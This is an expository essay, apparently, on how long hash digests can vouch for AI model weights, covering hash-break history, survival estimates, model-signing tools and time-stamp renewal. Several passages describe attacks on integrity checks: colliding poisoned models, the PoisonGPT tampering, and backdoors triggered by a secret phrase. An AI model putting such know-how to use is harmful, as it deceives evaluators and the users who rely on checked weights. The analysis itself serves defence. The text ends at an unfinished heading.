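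A full proof would have to settle whether P equals NP, which is an open question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Preimage search belongs to NP, since anyone can check a proposed file by hashing it. If P equalled NP, preimages could be found in polynomial time for any family of hash functions with ever longer digests. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it. Even a proof that they differ would not show that SHA-256 is secure, because it would show only that some problems in NP are hard.

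The Exponential Time Hypothesis made a stronger claim about one such problem, 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every clause in a formula, where a typical clause is "x1 is true or x5 is false or x9 is true". The hypothesis was that the time needed for the hardest formulas grows as 2^(cn) for some constant c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning that the exponent divided by n approaches zero as n increases. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

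This matters to hash functions in principle because an attacker can write a preimage search as a 3-SAT formula, with a variable for each bit of the unknown file and for the result of each logic operation. For SHA-256, the number of variables, n, would be about 100,000, roughly the number of logic operations in one evaluation. To beat brute force, a 3-SAT algorithm would need a running time below 2^256, which is about 2^(n/390).

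The refutation does not guarantee this, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit, and SHA-256 has a fixed size. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log2 n) steps would refute the hypothesis but would need about 2^6,000 steps here. Even a much faster algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need about 2^316, which is slower than trying files at random. SHA-256 would not necessarily have been safe if the hypothesis had been true, because the hypothesis concerned only the hardest formulas of each size, and the ones that describe SHA-256 might be easier.

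The refutation has already had some effect on public-key cryptography. CIRG mentions new attacks that use it against structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Nobody appears to have published a similar result for a hash function. But computer scientists had believed the hypothesis largely because many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, and confidence in SHA-256 rests on the same kind of evidence.

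## How long cryptographic primitives last, and how far the record can be projected

Researchers have found practical collisions for six of the eleven hash functions in the table below, between 1 and 22 years after publication. They have found practical second preimages for only one, Snefru. The oldest function in the table dates from 1989, so any forecast over centuries has to extrapolate from less than four decades of experience.

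### Lifespans so far

Valerie Aurora's *Lifetimes of popular cryptographic hashes* charts the status of 11 functions in each year from 1990 to 2017, with colours ranging from "considered strong" to "collision found". The table below keeps ten of these functions, replaces HAVAL-128 with Whirlpool, a design from 2000 with a 512-bit digest, and extends the record to December 2026. For hash functions, the two middle columns give the first collision attacks on the full function. "None" next to a practical break means nobody had published a theoretical one first. The last three rows cover DES, a former US encryption standard; Rainbow, a signature scheme; and SIKE, a key-agreement scheme.

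| Primitive | Published | First theoretical break | First practical break | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD2 | 1989 | 2009 | None | Digest now too short; theoretical preimage attack since 2004 |
| Snefru, two passes | 1990 | None | 1991 | Second preimages also practical |
| MD4 | 1990 | None | 1995 | Theoretical preimage attack since 2008 |
| MD5 | 1992 | None | 2004 | Theoretical preimage attack since 2009 |
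| RIPEMD | 1992 | None | 2004 | No preimage attack on the full function |
| SHA-0 | 1993 | 1998 | 2004 | Replaced by SHA-1 in 1995 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | US government use due to end in 2030 |
| RIPEMD-160 | 1996 | None | None | Unbroken, but a brute-force collision takes only 2^80 |
| Whirlpool | 2000 | None | None | Unbroken |
| SHA-2 | 2001 | None | None | Unbroken; collision attacks reach 38 of SHA-256's 64 steps |
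| SHA-3 | 2008 | None | None | Unbroken; collision attacks reach 6 of 24 rounds |
| DES | 1977 | 1992 | 1994 | Brute force practical since 1997 |
| Rainbow | 2005 | 2020 | 2022 | Broken |
| SIKE | 2017 | None | 2022 | Broken |

Some of these dates depend on definitions. NIST published a draft of SHA-2 in 2001 and adopted it in 2002. Mitsuru Matsui recovered a DES key in 1994, but needed 2^43 blocks for which he knew both the original and the encrypted version. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2019) considers DES never practically broken by cryptanalysis, only limited by its short key. He also calls a primitive "broken" as soon as an attack looks feasible in the near future, and gives 2^80 operations as an example. By that standard, SHA-1 lasted 10 years instead of 22, because the 2005 attack needed 2^69 operations.

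Rainbow and SIKE failed more suddenly than SHA-1. According to Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the attack on Rainbow recovers a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop, and the attack on SIKE takes about ten minutes on one processor core. NIST had selected SIKE for the fourth round of its post-quantum competition a few weeks before the attack.

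### The second-preimage record

In February 2017, Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn reviewed the attacks on 21 hash functions in Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*. The review rates nine of them unsafe against collisions, including MD2, whose only weakness against collisions is its short digest. Two-pass Snefru is the only one it rates unsafe against preimages and second preimages.

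Ralph Merkle designed Snefru just before differential cryptanalysis became public in 1990. Biham's *New Techniques for Cryptanalysis of Hash Functions and Improved Attacks on Snefru* describes the attack that he and Adi Shamir found soon afterwards. Snefru mixes the running state and a block of the file in passes of 64 rounds. In each round, one byte selects an entry from a table, and Snefru XORs that entry into the two neighbouring words. The attacker changes a few bytes that Snefru doesn't use to select an entry until late in the first pass. Once Snefru uses them, the difference spreads from word to word. It stops spreading for a while if the byte that selects the next entry is the same for the original and changed blocks, which has a probability of 2^-8.

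This has to happen five times, with a combined probability of 2^-40. The attacker can arrange the first two in advance, so about one attempt in 2^24, or 17 million, gives a second preimage. Brute force would take 2^128 attempts. The same approach takes about 2^56 attempts against three passes and at least 2^88 against four. In 2008 Biham still described an eight-pass version as secure.

Wilcox-O'Hearn also wrote that none of the other functions had a preimage attack that beat brute force, even in theory. This is true only if we measure an attack by multiplying the number of evaluations by the number of stored items. The table applies this measure to six functions, using the review's figures. HAVAL, GOST and Tiger are other designs from the 1990s.

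| Function | Brute force | Evaluations | Stored items | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD2 | 2^128 | 2^72 | 2^72 | 2^144 |
| MD4 | 2^128 | 2^95 | 2^38 | 2^133 |
| MD5 | 2^128 | 2^123 | 2^48 | 2^171 |
| HAVAL, three passes | 2^256 | 2^225 | 2^68 | 2^293 |
| GOST | 2^256 | 2^192 | 2^70 | 2^262 |
| Tiger | 2^192 | 2^189 | 2^8 | 2^197 |

All six have theoretical breaks under the usual convention, which counts only evaluations. Aumasson justifies multiplying evaluations by storage with Bernstein's argument against quantum collision searches, that the same hardware could run a brute-force search instead. But Aumasson adds that storage is cheaper than processors, so the product overstates the cost of an attack that uses a lot of storage.

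The measure gives a sensible answer for MD2. The first preimage attack, in 2004, took about 2^104 evaluations, and Knudsen and Mathiassen reduced this to 2^97 in *Preimage and Collision Attacks on MD2*. The later attack in the table takes only 2^72, but at 16 bytes per item it would need about 76 billion terabytes of storage.

The measure overstates MD4's security. At 16 bytes per item, the attack needs about 4.4 terabytes of storage. If MD4 could be computed as fast as all Bitcoin miners together computed SHA-256 in 2025, the attack's 2^95 evaluations would take about seven and a half months, while a brute-force search would take more than five billion years. This excludes the time to read the stored items, and nobody has built such hardware for MD4. Even so, MD4 is much closer to a practical second-preimage attack than the review's rating of "safe" suggests.

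RIPEMD has also come close to a theoretical break. In 2011 Lei Wang and colleagues published a second-preimage attack on 47 of its 48 steps. But nobody appears to have published a practical second preimage for any of the other 20 functions in the review, before 2017 or since.

### A survival estimate

The simplest way to project this record is to assume that every function has the same constant risk of a break each year. The risk is the number of breaks divided by the number of function-years, where one function-year is one function on public record for one year. If the rate is r, the chance that a function survives t years is

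S(t) = e^(−rt).

For example, at a rate of one break per 60 function-years, 19% of functions (e^(−100/60)) remain unbroken after a century, and about 6 in 100 million (e^(−1000/60)) after a millennium.

The calculation has to include functions that nobody has broken. Statisticians call these observations censored, because any break would come after the record ends. Each one adds its years to the total without adding a break. Using only the six functions with practical collisions, which lasted 10.5 years on average, would make hash functions look about three times as fragile as the full record does.

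| Kind of break | Breaks | Function-years | Function-years per break | Survive a century | Survive a millennium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, theoretical or practical | 7 | 164 | 23 | 1.4% | 3 in 10^19 |
| Collision, practical | 6 | 199 | 33 | 4.9% | 8 in 10^14 |
| Second preimage, theoretical or practical | 4 | 248 | 62 | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Second preimage, practical | 1 | 305 | 305 | 72% | 3.8% |

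These figures cover the eleven hash functions in the first table and count whole calendar years up to 2026. The second-preimage rows include preimage attacks but leave out Kelsey and Schneier's method for very long files, which would count as an attack on every function that uses the Merkle-Damgård construction.

The rates are very uncertain because there have been so few breaks. Even if breaks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of surviving a century without a practical collision would be 0.1% to 33%. For practical second preimages it would be wider, at 16% to 99%, because that estimate is based on Snefru alone.

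The uncertainty matters even more over a millennium. One way to account for it is to average over all possible rates, weighting each by how well it fits the record, instead of using the single best rate. If every order of magnitude of the rate starts with equal weight, the chance of survival becomes (T/(T+t))^k, where T is the number of function-years, t is the number of years projected and k is the number of breaks. This raises the chance of surviving a millennium from 8 in 10^14 to about 2 in 100,000 for practical collisions, and from 3.8% to 23% for practical second preimages. Both methods use the same data, so the tiny probabilities in the last column mostly come from treating the rate as known.

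The formula also assumes that the risk never falls. No function in the table has suffered its first practical collision after the age of 22, and the oldest is 37. The Kaplan-Meier method, which doesn't assume any particular shape for the survival curve, gives a 44% chance of lasting 22 years without a practical collision, and the same chance of lasting 37. The constant-rate formula gives 33% at 37 years. Projections beyond that age depend entirely on the assumption that the risk doesn't fall.

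Bernstein discusses a model by Daniel Brown in which every cryptosystem is breakable and the chance of finding a break approaches 100% exponentially with the time spent searching, at a rate that may differ between systems. Bernstein objects that this model is hard to test, because a broken system seems to confirm it and an unbroken one may need more time. If some functions have no feasible attack, the survival curve levels off above zero. If there were a 50% chance that SHA-256 had no feasible attack, its chance of surviving a millennium would be at least 50%, however quickly breakable functions were broken.

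### Related designs and early failures

The breaks in the table were not independent. MD5, RIPEMD, SHA-0 and SHA-1 all descend from MD4. Three of the six practical collisions came in August 2004. Wang's team announced the MD5 and RIPEMD collisions in one short paper, which also covered MD4 and HAVAL-128, and Antoine Joux and colleagues announced the SHA-0 collision. Counting advances in cryptanalysis instead of broken functions gives three or four events, or one per 50 to 66 function-years. Bernstein found the same pattern in public-key cryptography, where a single paper broke all four schemes of one type that NIST had selected.

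This dependence makes the rate more uncertain. It also means related functions may fail together, which is why NIST wanted SHA-3 to differ from SHA-2.

The table also leaves out most of the functions that failed early, because few people remember them. NIST accepted 51 candidates into the first round of the SHA-3 competition in December 2008 and reduced them to 14 the following July (NIST, 2012). During that round, TU Graz's *The SHA-3 Zoo* recorded that the designers of ten candidates had already withdrawn them or conceded that they were broken. That is at least one failure per four function-years, a far higher rate than for the famous functions. Experts were therefore still producing weak hash functions in 2008, and competitions were removing them before anyone relied on them.

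Other competitions began in much the same way. Bernstein cites an estimate that about a third of the 15 AES candidates would have been publicly broken within a year. In NIST's post-quantum competition, researchers broke 21 of 69 submissions during the first round, which lasted just over a year. By November 2023 they had broken 12 of the other 48, or about one break per 15 to 20 system-years. "Broken" here means that the smallest version is known to be easier to attack than AES-128, so it includes theoretical breaks.

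The falling rate suggests that a function that has survived years of attack is safer than a new one, and that the constant-rate formula overestimates its risk of failure. But submissions selected by experts failed more often than those they passed over. Ten of the 28 that NIST chose for the second round later failed, compared with two of the 20 others that were still unbroken when it chose. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that its choice drew more attackers to those schemes. These are public-key schemes, whose mathematical structure gives attackers more to work with, so their failure rates probably overstate the risk to hash functions.

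### Research effort, AI and secret attacks

Calendar years are a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break a function. MD2 was public for 15 years before anyone published a preimage attack on it, while dozens of competing teams were attacking SHA-3's candidates within weeks. Years of work by skilled cryptanalysts would be a better measure, but nobody has counted them. A long unbroken record may therefore mean either that a function is strong or that few people have attacked it.

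AI could change how much cryptanalysis is done each year. If it increased the effective effort tenfold, a century would be equivalent to a millennium in the table above, and the estimated chance of surviving a century without a practical second preimage would fall from 72% to 3.8%. No one has yet measured the increase well. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the HAWK attack as very meaningful but the attack on seven-round AES as a small advance in knowledge. It also questions whether the AES attack would run faster than earlier ones.

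The dates in the table are for public attacks, and secret ones may have come earlier. IBM's designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974, about 16 years before Biham and Shamir published it. In 1995, three years before the first public attack on SHA-0, the NSA had it replaced without explaining the flaw, so Wilcox-O'Hearn treats it as unsafe from that year. Flame's makers had their own attack on MD5, but researchers had already published MD5 collisions.

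The estimated rate would change little if secret breaks preceded public ones by a few years. If every practical collision after Snefru's had been found secretly three years earlier, the rate would rise from one per 33 function-years to one per 31. The larger risk is that a function in the "unbroken" rows already has a secret break, because its users would have no reason to replace it.

### Whether hash design has matured

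Aurora advises programmers to have a plan for changing hash functions every few years if their systems identify files by digest and accept files from malicious users. Another reading of the same history is that designers have learned how to make hash functions that last. In 2017, Wilcox-O'Hearn noticed that no prominent function published since about 2000 had suffered a collision, but warned that this might be only a 17-year hiatus, which has now lasted about 26 years.

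The table's seven functions from 1995 or earlier had six practical collisions in 100 function-years. RIPEMD-160, Whirlpool, SHA-2 and SHA-3 have had none in 99 function-years. If collisions occurred at the same rate in these newer functions, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 380, or about 1 in 20 if the six collisions count as only three independent events. Both figures overstate the evidence somewhat, because Wilcox-O'Hearn drew the line between old and new after seeing which functions had failed. Still, they support the view that newer functions are harder to break.

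Ninety-nine function-years without a break are too few to show that these functions will last a century. The 95% upper limit on the break rate is about one per 33 function-years, and at that rate only 5% of the functions would remain unbroken after a century. Adding the six other modern functions in Wilcox-O'Hearn's review raises that figure to 23%. But four of the six were finalists in the SHA-3 competition, so NIST had already removed the candidates that failed early.

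The case for confidence therefore rests mainly on how the functions work. *Symmetric key cryptanalysis howto* (2021) predicts that much of today's standardised cryptography will survive, and rejects the view that every construction is eventually broken. Aumasson thinks AES will probably outlast the human species, and that nobody is likely ever to break SHA-3 or find practical preimages for MD5.

Aumasson argues that an attack on a reduced version is a negative result, because it shows that skilled people tried to break the full function and failed. Designers choose a high number of rounds so that nobody can eliminate their function from a competition, and standards bodies rarely lower it even when they know it is excessive. He also disputes the saying that attacks always get better, arguing that a known technique usually improves only a little at a time and that big advances come from new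 kinds of attack. He therefore proposed 10 rounds for SHA-3 instead of 24, 9 for AES-128 instead of 10, and 8 for the cipher ChaCha instead of 20.

His account of big advances also describes how a function that seems safe might fail. Snefru failed this way within about a year, when a new kind of attack appeared.

The size of the margin also varies. Aumasson quotes Schneier's 2009 advice that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as cryptanalysts can break. Applied to the best collision attacks on hash functions, this rule would give SHA-3 between 12 and 18 rounds, fewer than its actual 24, but would give SHA-256 between 76 and 114 steps, more than its actual 64. Aumasson's argument for fewer rounds is much stronger for SHA-3, and he did not propose reducing the number of steps in SHA-256.

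Aumasson (2025), in *6 years after too much crypto*, checked his proposals for versions of AES, ChaCha, SHA-3 and the hash function BLAKE2 with fewer rounds, and found that all had held up. Six years is a short test, however, because four primitives over six years make only 24 primitive-years. Even at the table's rate of one practical collision per 33 function-years, the chance of no break would be about 49%. His proposals did face a harder test than the standard versions, since having fewer rounds makes them easier to attack.

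Attacks on shorter versions of ChaCha also improved substantially. The best attack on six rounds fell from 2^127 operations to 2^57, and the best on seven rounds fell from 2^238 to 2^148. Both need impossible amounts of data, and nobody has published an attack on eight rounds. But these improvements are far larger than the one Aumasson reported in 2019, when the estimate for seven rounds had fallen by a factor of only a few thousand in 11 years. ChaCha's designer, Daniel Bernstein, considers eight rounds too risky.

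Aumasson's prediction about SHA-256 was less successful. He wrote in *Too Much Crypto* that cryptanalysts seemed to have given up looking for SHA-256 collisions, and he thought they were unlikely to get around the function's complexity. Cryptanalysts have since extended the collision record by seven steps.

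## What a checksum on AI weights must withstand over centuries

How long a hash function must last depends on what people use the digest for. A digest of an AI model's weights lets users check that they are running the same model somebody tested or approved. Most users need this check only until they replace the model, within a few years. An archive might need it for much longer, and so might an institution that wanted to keep one AI system in charge of something for centuries.

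### Error correction and lock-in

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that such an institution is feasible, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that AGI would let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. The paper calls this lock-in and does not argue that it is likely or desirable.

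Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors have different views. Finnveden and two coauthors suggest storing an institution's goal as one or more digital minds. Whenever it was unclear what the goal required, the institution would start a fresh copy of a stored mind and ask it. The institution would also often reset its working AI systems to a previously tested state. Both methods require the stored copies to stay the same.

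The authors rely on digital error correction for this. The simplest version stores each bit several times and regularly resets every copy to the majority value. In December 2022 Finnveden estimated, in reply to a reader, how much storage this would take. The estimate uses an error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 × 10^-11 flips per bit per day and assumes a daily vote. For a petabyte (10^15 bytes) kept for a billion years, it gives these results:

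- With one copy of each bit, any given bit has a 0.4% chance of never flipping.
- With three copies, the vote fails only if two copies flip on the same day, but this still leaves a million or more errors in the petabyte.
- With five copies, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of staying intact.

Earthquakes and accidents can destroy a whole site, so Finnveden added four more, bringing the total to 25 petabytes. If each site had a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day and restored it within a day, the chance of never losing all five at once would be 99.96%.

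At the same error rate, about 17 bits a day would flip in an unprotected 140-gigabyte model. With five copies of each bit, the chance of any error in a billion years would be about 1 in 70 million.

The authors' section on preserving information does not mention hash functions. They note that error correction assumes independent errors, which deliberate changes are not. Someone who changes the same bit in three of five copies controls the majority vote, and the next reset spreads the change to the other two. The authors accept that "intelligent action" could still destroy what the institution has stored. Their answer is an institution with overwhelming military power and enough loyal AI systems to watch everybody else.

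A digest is a partial defence that needs far fewer resources. It cannot repair a file, but anyone who has the correct digest can detect a deliberate change without trusting the people who store the copies.

In February 2023 Finnveden also considered an AI system that kept its goals in a "values-file", which an institution could protect separately from the rest of the system. Today's models have no such file. Whatever goals they have are spread through the weights, so a digest has to cover all the weights.

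### How developers hash model files today

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing AI models in June 2025. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signature file lists every file in the model with its digest, and one digital signature covers the whole list. The list can include the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. To check a model, the software verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new digests with those in the signed list.

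The software for this standard comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing programs. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the software uses SHA-256 unless the user chooses BLAKE2 or BLAKE3. It can hash each file whole or in one-gigabyte shards. Sharding a 140-gigabyte file would produce 140 digests, which the software can compute in parallel, and a mismatch would show which gigabyte had changed.

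Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, also uses SHA-256. It stores large files outside the Git repository and replaces each one with a short pointer file. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer contains the file's SHA-256 digest and size. The site's newer storage system, Xet, cuts each file into chunks. The specification's page on *Hashing* explains that Xet hashes each chunk with BLAKE3 and combines these hashes in a tree, with a single 256-bit hash at the top. Uploaders still have to supply the SHA-256 pointer.

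Nobody has published a break of SHA-256, BLAKE2 or BLAKE3. But the pointer file is stored in Git, which still uses SHA-1 by default. Someone who records only the Git commit hash, and not the SHA-256 digest of the weights, may therefore be relying on SHA-1 as well.

### Four threats

The table lists four ways altered weights might pass a check. The second and third rows give the number of evaluations the best known attack would need for a 140-gigabyte file.

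| Threat | Property needed | MD5 | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | A damaged file has an effectively random digest | Missed with probability 2^-128 | 2^-160 | 2^-256 |
| An outsider alters honest weights | Second-preimage resistance | 2^97 | 2^129 | 2^225 |
| A dishonest maker prepares two models | Collision resistance | 2^39 | 2^63.4 | 2^128 |
| Someone replaces the recorded digest | None that a hash function can have | No protection | No protection | No protection |

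Random corruption is the easiest kind to detect. The attacks on MD5 don't weaken it here, because they rely on changes chosen to follow a differential path, and failing hardware causes random errors. If a million people each checked a newly damaged copy every second for a billion years, the chance that MD5 would miss even one damaged copy would be about 1 in 10^16.

### An outsider who alters honest weights

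If the maker was honest, an outsider who wants to change the weights has to produce an altered file that matches the existing digest. The file must still work as a model, but this adds little protection, because the attacker can vary the least significant bits of the weights with hardly any effect on how the model behaves.

Someone attacking a digest meant to last for centuries can work for centuries, use whatever methods and machines people invent in that time, and needs to succeed only once. By comparison, the Blast-RADIUS attack on MD5 logins had to produce a collision before the equipment timed out, usually within a minute.

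MD5's security margin is too small for a checksum that must last centuries. At the rate all Bitcoin miners together computed SHA-256 in 2025, the 2^97 MD5 evaluations needed to find a second preimage would take about two and a half years. Nobody has built such hardware for MD5, and the calculation ignores the work of comparing each result with two billion intermediate states. The same calculation gives about 11 billion years for SHA-1, so an attacker would need a better method, and a much better one for SHA-256. The record of past hash functions suggests that about 72% would last a century without a practical second preimage, but that estimate is based on a single break.

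An outsider may not need to match the digest if nobody checks it. In 2023 a security company demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, a public model that it edited to state a falsehood and uploaded under a name resembling the real developer's. Google (2023) argued that signatures would make such attacks detectable, because a tampered model would either fail the check or be traceable to whoever signed it.

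### A maker who prepares two models

A dishonest maker has an easier task because they control the file before anyone hashes it. Like the forgers of the 2008 and Flame certificates, they could prepare two files with the same digest and have only the harmless one approved. An evaluator would test a well-behaved model and sign its digest. The maker could later deliver a badly behaved model with the same digest, and the evaluator's signature would be valid for it too.

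A model's maker writes the whole file, so unlike the certificate forgers, they don't have to predict what an authority will fill in. Recording the file's size doesn't help, because the two models can be the same size.

An employee or intruder who can change the file before anyone records its digest is in the same position as a dishonest company head. An institution that trains its own AI system and records the digest itself therefore also needs collision resistance, unless it trusts everyone who had access to the file.

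### Weight files compared with PDFs

In some ways weight files suit this attack better than PDFs. The bytes that make two files collide look random, so the attacker has to hide them in a document, for example in an image comment. Weights already look much like random numbers, and nobody reads through billions of them. Small changes to a few weights usually make little difference to the model.

A PDF viewer follows instructions in the file, so the colliding bytes in the SHAttered PDFs could select one of two pictures. A plain list of weights has no instructions that could choose between two models. An identical-prefix collision would give two models that differ in at most a few dozen weights, and the attacker would have to make that small difference matter. A chosen-prefix collision allows much larger differences but takes more computation.

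Some model formats can also contain program code, which removes this obstacle. Schneier's *More MD5 Collisions* described two PostScript documents with the same MD5 digest but different meaningful text. One of his readers pointed out that a PostScript document is a program that displays the text, and that the same method would work for "anything programmable". Newer model formats such as safetensors contain only the weights and a description of their layout.

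Deng, Zhang and Shao published this attack for MD5 in *Seeing Is Not Always Believing* (2023). They used a chosen-prefix collision to give two models of equal size, one of them poisoned, the same digest. In their scenario, the attacker puts both on public websites, and a victim who checks the digest accepts the poisoned one. They also proposed a way to recognise such collisions.

This attack requires the attacker to make both models, so it can't replace a file that another developer has already released. It also doesn't work against OpenSSF's standard or Hugging Face's pointers when they use SHA-256. Nobody appears to have published two models with the same SHA-1 digest, though Leurent and Peyrin estimated in 2020 that a chosen-prefix collision would cost about $45,000.

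### When the collision has to exist

The maker has to prepare the collision before the evaluator records the digest, but can use it at any time afterward. Flame's makers probably computed theirs in 2010, and researchers identified it in 2012. A second model with the same digest could stay hidden for much longer, since somebody only has to keep the file.

Suppose an evaluator records a model's SHA-256 digest in 2026 and cryptographers publish a practical collision attack in 2060. Anyone could then make new pairs of colliding models, but the attack would not produce a different model with the 2026 digest, because that would take a second preimage. If the model's maker was honest, the digest would still show in 2061 that nobody had altered the weights. If the maker was dishonest, the digest would still be good evidence of this, unless the maker had a secret collision attack in 2026. A SHA-256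 digest first recorded in 2061 would give no such assurance if the evaluator didn't trust the maker.

This reasoning depends on knowing when somebody recorded the digest, which the digest itself doesn't show, and what attackers secretly knew at the time. AI companies are a special case because the company that makes the weights may also have the best cryptanalysis tools. Anthropic and OpenAI already know of weaknesses they have not published, though there is no evidence that these affect SHA-256.

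If two different models with the same digest were found in 2126, people would have good reason to suspect that somebody had prepared them together. The digest would not show which of the two the evaluator had tested. Later examiners might still find traces of the attack in the file, as Stevens did with Flame's certificate. His test for MD5 takes about 224 times as long as hashing, so a computer that hashed a 140-gigabyte file in four minutes would need about 15 hours to test it. Nobody can write such a test for SHA-256 yet, because nobody knows what traces a collision attack on the full function would leave.

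### Replacing the recorded digest

An attacker who can change the stored digest doesn't need to break the hash function. They can alter the weights, hash the new file and replace the old digest with the new one. A SHA-256 digest is only 32 bytes long, so people can keep copies in many places, but a later user still has to know which copy to trust.

OpenSSF's standard protects the list of digests with a digital signature, but the signature may fail sooner than the hash function. The example in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) creates a signing key on P-256, one of the elliptic curves that experts now suspect are weak. An attacker who could work out the secret key from the public one could sign a new list for altered weights, even if SHA-256 were still secure. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes changes that let operators choose which signature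 algorithms to accept, including post-quantum ones in future.

Sigstore can also record each signing in a public log that people can add to but not delete from. A signer who monitors the log can notice a signature they did not make. Over centuries, this works only if someone preserves the log and someone still knows which entries are genuine.

### What a matching digest leaves open

A matching digest shows that the file is the same as the one somebody hashed earlier, but not that the model was any good. If its maker trained it to misbehave in response to a secret phrase, every exact copy will too. Google wrote that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model. Google (2025) hopes to extend signing to training data, which would give later users some evidence of how a model was made.

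The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) advises users to decide whether they trust a signer before checking the signature, and to trust that signer less if a signed claim turns out to be false. This gives a company a reason to be honest while it has a reputation to lose, but it is less helpful to someone reading the claims of a company that closed two hundred years earlier.

The same weights can also behave differently in different software. The program that runs a model may add instructions to the user's request, and it controls how the model's output becomes text. OpenSSF's list can cover the configuration and tokenizer, but it doesn't prove which program reads them. Even with the same program, two kinds of chip may round calculations differently, which occasionally changes an answer.

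Sharif has proposed an internet standard under which each output would carry a P-256 signature linking it to a particular model version and deployment configuration. Users would still have to trust whoever signed the output.

Future users may also have to convert the weights to a format their software can read, which changes the file's digest even if every weight stays the same. Sigstore's developers say they could later hash each tensor, or array of weights, separately. Some digests might then stay valid if the file is rearranged, but not if the way it stores the numbers changes. An archive that relies on a digest of the whole file has to keep the original file and a way to read it.

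If an AI system keeps learning by changing its weights, the digest no longer matches. If it stores what it learns in separate notes, the digest still matches, but the system's behaviour may change. Finnveden et al. warn that error correction does not prevent an AI system's goals from changing as it learns, which is one reason they suggest frequent resets.

In a comment on their post, Wei Dai objected that a convincing but wrong argument could exploit a flaw in an AI system's reasoning and lead it to pursue something its makers had not intended. A digest of the weights would not reveal this, because the original weights would contain the same flaw. Finnveden replied that an institution could give most of its AI systems narrow jobs and allow none of them to do anything resembling philosophy, but that this seemed like a bad idea.

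## How to keep proof of unaltered weights valid after a hash function is broken

A digest can remain good evidence after its hash function is broken if someone recorded the file again with a newer function before the break. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta suggested this renewal in 1991 as part of a system for proving when a digital document existed. Other methods don't rely on unproved assumptions about hash functions, but they require stored copies or secret keys.

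### Proving when somebody recorded a digest

A digest is good evidence only if somebody recorded it before attackers could forge a match, so renewal depends on when it was recorded. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) contrasted time-stamps with electronic payments. Payments already made remain valid if attackers later break the function that protects the payment system, but breaking the function behind a time-stamp casts doubt on every earlier time-stamp.

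In the basic scheme, a user sends a document's digest to a time-stamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. It never receives the document and doesn't have to store anything, but it could sign a false date.

One remedy is to link the time-stamps. Each certificate includes the digest from the previous request and a hash of the earlier links. The service can't give a document a future date, because it doesn't yet have the requests that will come just before that date. It can't backdate a document either, because other customers already hold the certificates from that time, which don't contain its digest. A dishonest service would have to invent a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust anyone who checked it. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (Just) later described a collusion attack on this 1991 scheme.

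Haber and Stornetta's other remedy uses the digest to select, in effect at random, a group of users who must all sign the time-stamp. If half of all users were willing to lie and 100 had to sign, a forger would need to try about 2^100 digests to get a group of only liars.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes how to date many files by publishing a single digest. A time-stamping service hashes the day's digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest remains. For a million files this takes 20 rounds. Each owner keeps the 20 neighbouring digests needed to compute the final digest from their file, a total of 640 bytes with SHA-256. The service prints the final digest in a newspaper, and libraries preserve it on microfilm. To change the date, an attacker would have to alter the copies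 in many libraries.

Neither the newspaper nor the linked chain relies on digital signatures to establish the date. This is a considerable advantage over long periods, because signature schemes may fail before hash functions do.

### Renewing a record

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned renewal into an internet standard for archives, some of which have to keep signed documents for 30 years or more. Suppose an archive recorded a model's SHA-256 digest in 2026 and wants to change to a newer function in 2046. It would proceed as follows:

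1. Check the file against the SHA-256 digest.
2. Hash the whole file with the new function.
3. Hash the old record, including its time-stamp, with the new function.
4. Join these two digests, hash the result with the new function, and get a time-stamp for it.
5. Keep the file, the old record and the new one.

The standard prescribes steps 2 to 4. The check in step 1 is a sensible addition because it reveals a damaged copy while somebody may still have a good one.

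In 2090, an examiner can use the newer function to confirm that the file and the old record are the ones the archive had in 2046, then check that the file matches the SHA-256 digest from 2026. If SHA-256 was still secure in 2046, nobody had a different file with that digest at the time, so the weights are the same as in 2026. The same reasoning works for any number of renewals, as long as each earlier record was secure until the next renewal and the latest is secure when the examiner checks it.

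The examiner therefore needs to know when each function failed. An archive can store these dates with the record, and the standard gives "SHA1 valid until 2010" as an example. But the time-stamp does not protect the stored dates, so the examiner has to confirm them from another source.

If only the signature on a time-stamp is becoming weak, the archive can hash the old time-stamp and get a new one for it, without reading the weights. Archives whose time-stamps carry P-256 signatures should do this soon if experts' suspicions about that curve are right. If the hash function is becoming weak, the archive has to read and hash every file again. The *ERSEvidenceRecord* class in Bouncy Castle, an open-source cryptography library, supports both kinds of renewal.

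### Why the old digest is not enough

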